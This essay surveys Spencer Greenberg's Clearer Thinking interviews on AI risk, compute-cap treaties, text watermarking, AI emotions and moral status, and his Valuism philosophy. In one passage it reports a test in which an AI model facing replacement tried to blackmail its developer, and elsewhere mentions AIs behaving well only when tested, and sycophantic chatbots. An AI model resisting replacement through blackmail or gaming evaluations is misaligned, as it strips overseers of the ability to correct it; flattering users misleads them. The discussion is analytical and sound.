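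Greenberg's example was a present-day model with access to his email and bank account, told to make money while he slept. By morning it might have taken 20,000 actions. Checking them at ten seconds each would take him more than 55 hours.

Aguirre thinks a superintelligence could be safe only if it protected people without taking orders from them, as parents do with their children. Greenberg suggested that it could instead be like a genie, which is immensely powerful but obeys whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre's argument from speed doesn't quite rule this out. It shows that people couldn't approve each decision, but they might still set limits in advance, as an employer does with a budget. Whether those limits held would depend on whether the AI tried to get around them.

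Greenberg also raised the hope that smarter systems will be easier to control because they understand people better. Like Leahy, Aguirre replied that the systems might not care. He cited a test in which an Anthropic model learned that its developer planned to replace it and tried to blackmail him.

Aguirre would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train and run AI. Below the cap, he would rely mainly on safety standards and legal liability. Makers of systems that are intelligent, general and autonomous would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm their systems cause, even if they had been careful. Easier terms would apply to systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Unlike under Meindertsma's standard, developers would know in advance which designs to avoid. But no court could collect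 damages after human extinction, so the plan must rely on the cap to prevent it.

Greenberg asked about someone using a very powerful AI to take over the world. Aguirre worried less about this because he thinks an AI strong enough to defeat everyone else would probably be too strong for its owner to control. If he is wrong and the owner could control such an AI, Greenberg's worry about who would have it becomes more serious.

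### An agreement between the United States and China

Aguirre and Bourgon both think a halt would need the United States and China. MIRI has drafted an agreement, which Bourgon described to Greenberg in the 2026 episode of Clearer Thinking. Under it, each country would locate its AI chips and keep them in data centres that both could monitor. Owners would have to register any linked group of chips at least as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100s. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that developers already exceed. Inspectors would monitor training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

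An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Sixteen of them running at full speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with slightly fewer chips could do some research without being detected, but would struggle to train a banned model.

Greenberg asked how easily a country could cheat. Bourgon said that three companies design the chips used in large data centres, one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of them, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to manufacture them. He thinks it is easier to stop someone building a big data centre than a uranium centrifuge. A country that suspected cheating could demand an inspection at short notice, an idea MIRI took from nuclear arms control. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their licence was renewed every month or so.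 He said most of the hardware for this exists but isn't yet tamper-proof enough to trust in a rival's hands.

The limit would weaken as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount required halved every year, for example, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations would fit under the limit in ten years. Bourgon therefore calls the agreement a stopgap that might last 10 or 20 years.

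Greenberg put to Bourgon the argument that AI powerful enough to be dangerous could also give everyone a superintelligent doctor. Bourgon said that giving up such benefits weighs on him, but that nobody would enjoy them if everyone died. He would keep today's chatbots and much specialised AI. When Greenberg asked whether the companies could agree among themselves, Bourgon said that this would help but might break competition law, and that others could still refuse to join.

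Political will is the hardest part. Greenberg said President Trump seemed opposed to regulating AI, but thought Trump would act if he believed the danger was real and expected credit for protecting the world. Bourgon would begin with a smaller agreement not to openly release models with dangerous abilities such as expert hacking. Each country could easily check whether others were complying, because open releases are public. Greenberg liked the idea of building on early successes.

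### Watermarking text

Greenberg has called for a more modest measure that also works best if competitors act together. In the July 2025 episode of Clearer Thinking on listeners' criticisms, he said that every large AI company should watermark the text its models generate. He thinks people should be able to tell which text is AI-generated, and teachers have no reliable way to do so.

In the method he described, the model slightly raises the probability of half of all words each time it picks one, and lowers the probability of the rest. The halves change at every step according to a rule that the company can reconstruct. A detector counts how often the text uses words from the favoured half. Ordinary writing should do so about 50% of the time. If a watermarked text of 1,000 words did so 60% of the time, the excess would be far too large to be luck. But all the words in a three-word answer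 would come from the favoured half by chance one time in eight, so the method can't identify short watermarked answers.

A listener had suggested that companies hold back from watermarking because it isn't technically feasible. Greenberg gave the strongest version of this argument, which was that people could remove the watermark, have another AI reword the text, or switch to a model that doesn't use one. He accepted all of this, but someone involved had told him that at least one company had a method that works, and he thinks even a small chance of being caught would deter many people. A student who has to reword an AI-written essay and still can't be sure of escaping detection may decide to write it themselves. Greenberg's own point to Hoffman about open models limits what watermarking could achieve, because anyone running such a model could turn the watermark off, so it would catch careless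 cheats much more often than organised propagandists.

### Dangers that don't need a rogue AI

Adam Russell, an anthropologist who directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, calls his position "apocaloptimism". In Clearer Thinking's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024), he said that disaster and enormous benefit are both plausible, and that what people do now will partly determine which one happens. He doubts forecasts that AI will change little, though he admits they could be right.

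Greenberg sorted opinion into four camps. Some people, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect AI to kill everyone, while others, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, expect something close to paradise. A third camp, in which he put the AI researcher Andrew Ng, sees a useful tool that won't transform the world. The fourth thinks AI is already doing harm, for example through biased algorithms and social media that spreads outrage. Russell added a fifth, people who would build AI whatever the risk because an adversary might build it first.

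Russell thinks that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction need many of the same remedies, such as audits and more transparent systems. When Greenberg asked where the two groups would diverge, Russell said Yudkowsky might want to shut everything down, but maintained that the shared measures would also help prevent extinction. They probably would help, up to a point. An audit can show that a hiring program treats applicants unfairly, but it is much harder to design one that catches an AI behaving well only because someone is testing it.

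Although Aguirre worries a lot about rogue AI, his greatest fear is that AI will intensify the incentives companies and governments already have. Social media companies, for example, maximise attention, and their users end up addicted and polarised. Greenberg explained that optimising hard for one thing means being willing to sacrifice any amount of everything else for a little more of it. Aguirre also fears that the AI race could cause a war, if one country attacked another to stop it from finishing a powerful AI.

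Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture thinks AI will most likely "ruin everything" unless people act. He told Greenberg in a 2025 episode of Clearer Thinking that institutions decay without maintenance and have fallen far behind technology. He would give laws expiry dates and test new policies in one city or state before applying them to a whole country. When he complained that constitutions are 250 years old, Greenberg disagreed, saying he would rather the United States followed its constitution more carefully because he doubts people today could write a better one.

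Greenberg and Alfour agreed that nobody gets a regulation right the first time, because people immediately look for ways round it. Greenberg asked, on behalf of a sceptical listener, whether AI companies already work by trial and error. Alfour answered that the companies are trying to automate their own research and reach superintelligence as fast as possible, which would leave no time to correct mistakes. This is an argument for slowing down, but institutions that Alfour considers too slow and decayed would have to write and enforce the rules.

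### Why informed people disagree

Greenberg told Hoffman that people should separate how dangerous AI is from how much danger is acceptable. Two people might both see a 10% chance of catastrophe, but one thinks humanity has to take the risk, while the other finds it as unacceptable as boarding a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. More evidence about AI won't settle this disagreement about values. Hoffman replied that some people will always accept the risk and build AI anyway, so the best course is to support developers who care about safety. His reply is about the effects of a pause, so someone who finds a 10% risk intolerable could still agree with it.

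Some disagreements are partly about words. Hoffman says larger models are easier to align, and Aguirre says more powerful ones are harder to control. Both could be right, since a model may follow requests more reliably but act too fast for anyone to supervise. Greenberg read the 2023 letter as a call to pause the release of new systems, while Hoffman thought it was about research. Meindertsma later described it as a call to pause the training of the largest models.

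Some questions of fact get settled over time. In 2024 Meindertsma could only predict that AI would become very good at finding software flaws, but by 2026 Bourgon could point to a model that seemed to match most experts at it. This still doesn't show how much damage such models will cause, which depends on how quickly people repair their software. Disputes about cause and effect, like this one, last longer, and nobody can test in advance whether China would respond to a pause by pausing too or by taking the lead.

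Answering a listener at the end of the Hoffman episode, Greenberg said AI safety wasn't his focus, but that people working on it seemed too isolated. He said many pursue their own plans while others doubt those plans, and he wanted leading researchers to explain to each other why they expect a given approach to fail.

Modest disagreements about the premises of an argument can produce a very large disagreement about its conclusion. Suppose the case for extinction has three premises: that companies will build AI far more capable than people, that if they do it will have goals nobody intended, and that if both happen it will kill everyone. Someone who assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, while someone who assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 puts it at 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 17, although they never differ by more than a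 factor of 3.5 on any one premise.

This kind of multiplication misleads if people forget that each probability has to assume the earlier premises are true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with each of three premises having a probability of 0.9, or safe, with each having a probability of 0.1. Each premise on its own has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of the results for the two worlds. If the first premise is true, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the other premises become more likely too. The calculation also leaves out other disasters, such as Aguirre's war, and makes guesses look like measurements.

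The result also doesn't determine what to do. Someone who puts the risk at 3% might support a pause because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who puts it at 50% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. When Greenberg asked what to do without a consensus, Alfour said governments should stop waiting for one. He said they should look for plans that work whether AI goes well, gives one group dominance or kills everyone, or prepare separate plans and decide in advance what would trigger each. He also wanted the heads of AI companies to debate their critics.

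Limiting the open release of the most dangerous models comes close to such a plan. Hoffman favours it because he fears criminals, and Bourgon because it could lead to a larger agreement. Aguirre thinks that open models have mostly been harmless so far but that openly releasing a fully autonomous, general AI would be disastrous. Greenberg agrees that keeping models on company servers is safer, though he told Hoffman in 2023 that he doubted anyone could stop open models from following close behind.

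## What his research and interviews say about human and artificial minds

An AI could gain more influence over people partly by understanding them better, and Greenberg has helped to measure one kind of understanding. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and AI systems could predict correlations between personality traits. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1. If people who agree with "I am an extraordinary person" tend to disagree with "I am easily discouraged", the correlation between the two statements is negative.

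The team took 249 pairs of statements from an existing personality questionnaire. About a third of the pairs were clearly negatively correlated, a third were clearly positively correlated, and the rest were correlated weakly or not at all. The human participants were 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology or related fields, 44% of them graduate students. Each participant saw 30 random pairs and guessed the correlations on a slider. The language models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each guessed the correlation for every pair three times.

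The fifth competitor was PersonalityMap, a specialised neural network from Greenberg's company Spark Wave, trained on almost a million pairs of statements, none of which included a statement from the test. Greenberg and his co-author Alexander Grishin created PersonalityMap, which the paper declares as a potential conflict of interest. The team registered its analysis in advance, which left less room to favour the company's product.

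| | Average error of one person or model run | Share of individual experts beaten | Correlation of pooled guesses with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | – | 0.88 |
| Experts | 0.20 | – | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 86% | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 99% | 0.91 |

A system beat an expert if it came closer to the truth on more than half of the pairs that the expert had answered. By that standard, all three systems beat most experts. Both the experts and the lay people did much better as groups. For each pair, the team took the median guess of each group's members who had answered it, so that individual mistakes partly cancelled out. The experts' median guesses tracked the real correlations better than either language model's guesses did. The experts' average error as a group was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's and PersonalityMap's,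 although the paper's discussion describes PersonalityMap as outperforming even the pooled experts.

Predictions can have a low average error without correlating well with the true values, and vice versa. Suppose three true correlations are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Guesses of 0.9, 0 and −0.9 match the pattern perfectly but have an average error of 0.4, while guessing zero every time gives an average error of only 0.2 without distinguishing between the three. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the language models did well on error partly because they estimated well how large such correlations usually are. Lay people exaggerated the correlations, but as a group they were good at judging which statements go together.

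Pooling answers also gave people an advantage, because one model's three answers were nearly identical and taking their median added little. In 2024, someone who could consult only one psychologist would probably have done better to ask Claude. The scores are a poor guide to newer models, and predicting patterns across a population is different from understanding an individual in conversation.

Greenberg's remarks about chatbots also reflect the models available at the time. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he asked ChatGPT to name his podcast's most prominent guests. Of the ten people it named, five had never been on the show, though he had been planning to invite a couple of them. At the time he found GPT-4 most useful when he could check an answer quickly, or when it didn't matter if one answer in ten was wrong.

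By August 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots*, he was more concerned about chatbots that agree too readily. He calls this "light gassing" because it is the opposite of gaslighting: it reinforces a false view of reality instead of denying a true one. Friends sometimes do it after a break-up by agreeing that the ex was to blame when that isn't true. Greenberg tells his own chatbots to argue every plausible side before reaching a conclusion and to say when he is wrong. He thinks this helps but doesn't solve the problem.

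### Representing an emotion and feeling it

A screenwriter told Greenberg that an AI has never gone to war or given birth. Greenberg said on the 2023 podcast that it has read thousands of first-hand accounts, so in a way it has more experience to draw on than any one human. This is a fair point about material for writing, but a person could read every account of childbirth without feeling the pain.

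Whether a model represents an emotion, whether it feels one, and whether it has moral status are separate questions. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake.

There is good evidence that models represent emotions. In the research on anger and disgust that Greenberg described on Clearer Thinking in May 2026, the part of a model that tracked each emotion became active when the model read about that emotion. Nobody had designed the model to do this. Greenberg's explanation was that a model can't continue a story about an angry character without somehow keeping track of the anger. He thought this might be the beginning of emotional intelligence.

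Malo Bourgon of MIRI compared it to the way early language models learned to predict what a short computer program would print. He added that nobody knows how closely the patterns inside a model resemble emotions. Changing these patterns changes the model's behaviour, so the model must be using them. But a novelist also uses an idea of a character's rage to write a scene, and may be calm while writing it.

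In Clearer Thinking's *Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs?* (2024, recorded in January), Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished consciousness from sentience. A being is conscious if it has experiences that feel like something from the inside, and sentient if some of those experiences feel good or bad. Greenberg gave the example of a sensor that can react to the chemicals in raspberries without smelling anything in the way a person does.

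Jim Rutt, a podcast host and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre, flatly denied in the 2023 episode that language models are conscious or sentient. He said people read too much into them because until now only humans have used language. He described the models as simple networks that pass information forward, with almost no internal loops and no ability to change themselves. Greenberg moved on without agreeing or disagreeing.

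Rutt's argument works only if consciousness requires loops or self-modification, which is disputed. It is also weaker for a model inside a larger system. Rutt was writing a program that turned a film synopsis into scenes by feeding a model's output back into the model, and he expected others to add memory and other parts of cognition.

Greenberg also raised with Sebo the difficulty of judging AI by the kinds of evidence used for animals. Scientists can study whether an injured animal tends its wounds or behaves differently after a painkiller, and they can ask how closely it is related to humans. An AI has no evolutionary history and can't take a painkiller. If it behaves as though it has feelings or goals, that may only be because its developers trained it to. Sebo agreed that people should heavily discount what a chatbot says about its inner life. He would look inside the system for structures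 that resemble the relevant ones in the brain, and would favour signs of consciousness that many competing theories accept. This approach still depends on theories that nobody has confirmed.

### Whether an AI's interests count

Sebo thinks people should give AI systems some moral consideration before they know whether the systems are conscious. He believes consciousness matters for moral status, but wants to allow at least a 1% chance that this standard is too strict. Some philosophers think agency, the ability to set and pursue one's own goals, is enough. On that view, an AI agent could have moral status without feeling anything. Sebo doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

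Even a small chance that AIs can suffer can matter a great deal if there are many of them. If a company ran a billion copies of an AI and there were a 1% chance that all of them could suffer, the expected number able to suffer would be ten million. Greenberg added that an AI running a million times faster than a brain might experience a million years in one year, if it had any experience at all. Sebo said nobody knows whether faster thinking makes time feel longer.

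Greenberg asked why anyone who accepts this reasoning should stop at insects rather than go on to bacteria. He observed that as creatures get simpler, they become less likely to matter but more numerous. Sebo didn't know where to stop. He said that giving a being some consideration doesn't mean putting it before one's family, and that people tend to dismiss beings it would be inconvenient to care about.

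Greenberg's hardest question for Sebo was what it would mean to harm an AI. Cutting off an insect's legs plausibly harms it, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model. Sebo had no answer and called for research. Without an answer, his argument gives little practical guidance. Someone who can't tell whether deleting a model would be good for it, bad for it or neither has no reason to keep it for the model's sake. The small chance of suffering is a better reason to study the question than to treat today's models in any particular way.

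Greenberg worried that developers could make AI conscious without noticing and end up torturing trillions of minds. Sebo was extremely worried about this too. He pointed out that people kill more than 100 billion captive land animals a year, although the evidence that those animals can suffer is much stronger than it is for AI.

Claire Boine, who teaches technology law at the European University Institute, is more certain that current chatbots feel nothing. She told Greenberg in the August 2026 episode that they have no personality or sentience of their own and mostly mirror the user. She therefore considers romantic relationships with them narcissistic. Chatbots have no needs, so users don't have to compromise and grow as they would with a human partner. She would change her mind if an AI could have feelings and choose whether to be in the relationship.

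Greenberg agreed that chatbots have no real needs "as far as we know". But he pointed out that people have deep relationships with animals, including some that may be unable to love them back. He also imagined a partner who was secretly an actor and would play the part forever, and said he would find this extremely disturbing. Together, the examples suggest that a relationship can be valuable without love on both sides, but that faking love can spoil it. A chatbot that tells a user it misses them is faking affection as the actor does, even if it has no true feelings to hide.

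Much of the harm Boine fears doesn't depend on what the chatbot feels. Someone who downloads a free companion app may not expect to become attached and, once attached, can't switch to a rival app the way a smoker can switch brands. Economists call such unforeseen harm to the buyer an internality. Greenberg compared the relationship to having a partner whose employer pays them by the hour and can tell them to advertise a product.

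### What people value for its own sake

Greenberg ties values to feelings as well. In *Intrinsic Values* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, he asked whether the ghosts in the video game Pac-Man value catching Pac-Man. He said that in some sense they might, if a programmer had used machine learning to train them to get close to Pac-Man. But he prefers to use "valuing" for a brain process that feels like something, and by that definition the ghosts don't value anything.

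Greenberg defines an intrinsic value as something a person values for its own sake and not for what it leads to. *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023) gives a test for finding one, in which a person imagines having the thing without its other good effects and asks whether it would still seem valuable. Food that had no taste, smell or nutritional value, and that nobody else wanted, would be worthless, so food is not an intrinsic value. Happiness passes the test for most people, who would still want to be happy even if nothing else came of it.

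The test is easy to get wrong. In the talk, Greenberg imagined someone who thinks they value a pile of gold coins for its own sake because they have ruled out wanting to spend it. They haven't ruled out wanting to melt it down into a statue of themselves.

For his first large survey, Greenberg gave people 60 possible values and asked which they held intrinsically. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) explains that he kept only the 215 participants who seemed to understand the idea, dropping about 30% of the data. In his American sample, 74% intrinsically valued their own happiness, 69% the happiness of people they knew, and 57% other people's freedom to pursue what they choose. Effective altruists stood out for caring about the happiness and suffering of strangers and animals, but most of them had other values too, and 44% valued believing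 true things.

The team later collected suggestions from the public (thousands, as Greenberg recalls), removed duplicates and sorted the rest into 22 categories. Clearer Thinking's *The Intrinsic Values Test*, a 20-minute quiz in which people rate 92 values, is based on these. Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019) reports how 321 Americans rated the values. Conservatives scored higher on spirituality (a correlation of 0.49) and purity (0.31), while progressives scored higher on diversity (0.38), freedom (0.34) and nature (0.32).

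The result for freedom surprised many readers. The wording probably contributed, since the statements covered creative expression, privacy and choices about one's own body. A list that mentioned taxes or gun ownership might have produced a different result. People within each political camp also vary a lot. Even for spirituality, the correlation of 0.49 means that politics accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

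### Valuism and its critics

Greenberg offers Valuism as a life philosophy in which people find effective ways to create more of what they intrinsically value. He was a utilitarian in his early twenties, but came to doubt that moral claims can be objectively true and needed another way to decide what to do. He says nobody is obliged to adopt Valuism. Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote the essays with him, is not a Valuist.

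He thinks most people don't already live this way, because they act largely out of habit or imitation, or keep pursuing something after it has stopped serving its purpose. His example is someone who goes into finance to gain independence, then works so hard for 30 years that they have none. In a later essay, Greenberg and Ace warn against putting one value above all the others. They say effective altruists are especially prone to this, and that it often makes people unhappy and produces less of what they value overall.

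In a comment on the EA Forum post *Valuism*, a reader who liked the essays called it potentially concerning that a Valuist could be a terrible person. Greenberg's producer, Josh Castle, raised the same objection on Clearer Thinking in July 2025. Greenberg replied that any life philosophy can lead to harm, and that most people have intrinsic values that restrain them. He said his own values would lead him to oppose someone who caused great harm. He had also seen hardly any evidence in the public's suggestions of intrinsic values that were harmful in themselves.

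However, people with cruel values may not have submitted them, and one value in Greenberg's 2018 survey, "That those who do bad things are punished", comes close to being harmful. It was among the values most associated with conservatives and with men. Someone who holds this as an intrinsic value wants wrongdoers to be punished even if the punishment deters nobody.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Valuism* feared that people would end up optimising their list of values instead of behaving well. This resembles specification gaming, except that the person is both the designer and the machine. Greenberg told a critic in the comments on *Valuism* that they were using "values" in a different sense. He may be right, but a written list can still leave out something its author cares about.

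Sebo said he totally agreed with Valuism as a life philosophy, but would be more sceptical of it as a theory of what morality is. He expects that love, knowledge and beauty will turn out to matter for one underlying reason, such as the good experiences they bring, much as physics found that very different objects consist of the same particles. Greenberg doesn't expect to find a single underlying reason.

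### Whose values an AI should follow

Boine told Greenberg that aligning AI with "human values" means little, because people disagree and each person's own values conflict. Someone has to choose among them, and at present AI companies do. She fears that calling this a problem of alignment makes a political decision look like a technical one. Bourgon likewise said that even if developers learned to give an AI whatever values they wanted, they would still have to know which to choose.

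Greenberg asked Boine whether she thought the idea of a value was ill-defined, but did not mention his own surveys, which support her point. If one person rates spirituality 5 and freedom 1, and another does the reverse, an AI that aimed for the average would rate both values 3 and represent neither person. The ratings also don't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. When someone at the 2018 talk asked how to balance conflicting values, Greenberg said he had no neat answer beyond careful reflection.

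Choosing only the most popular value would be worse. Greenberg asked the same audience to compare two worlds. In one, a machine keeps everyone blissful by convincing them every second that they are winning the Nobel Prize. In the other, people are very slightly less happy but see their lives more or less as they are. Many preferred the second, but an AI built to maximise happiness would choose the first. Greenberg said that a world designed around one or two values usually turns out frightening, even to its designer. He was talking about people's plans for improving the world, but his warning applies even more to an AI powerful enough to carry one out.

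Some people's values also conflict with building superintelligence at all. In the 2018 survey, one of the seven values most associated with conservatives was that a more intelligent life form should not replace humanity. Someone who holds that value intrinsically would object even if the replacement were wiser or happier.

An AI could instead help each user pursue their own values, much as Valuism recommends. That might work well for an assistant with modest abilities. But Greenberg said he would oppose a harmful Valuist, and he could hardly do so if that person controlled a superintelligence and he didn't. Valuism helps one person decide what to do, but it doesn't tell people with conflicting values how to decide together, which Boine wants them to do democratically.
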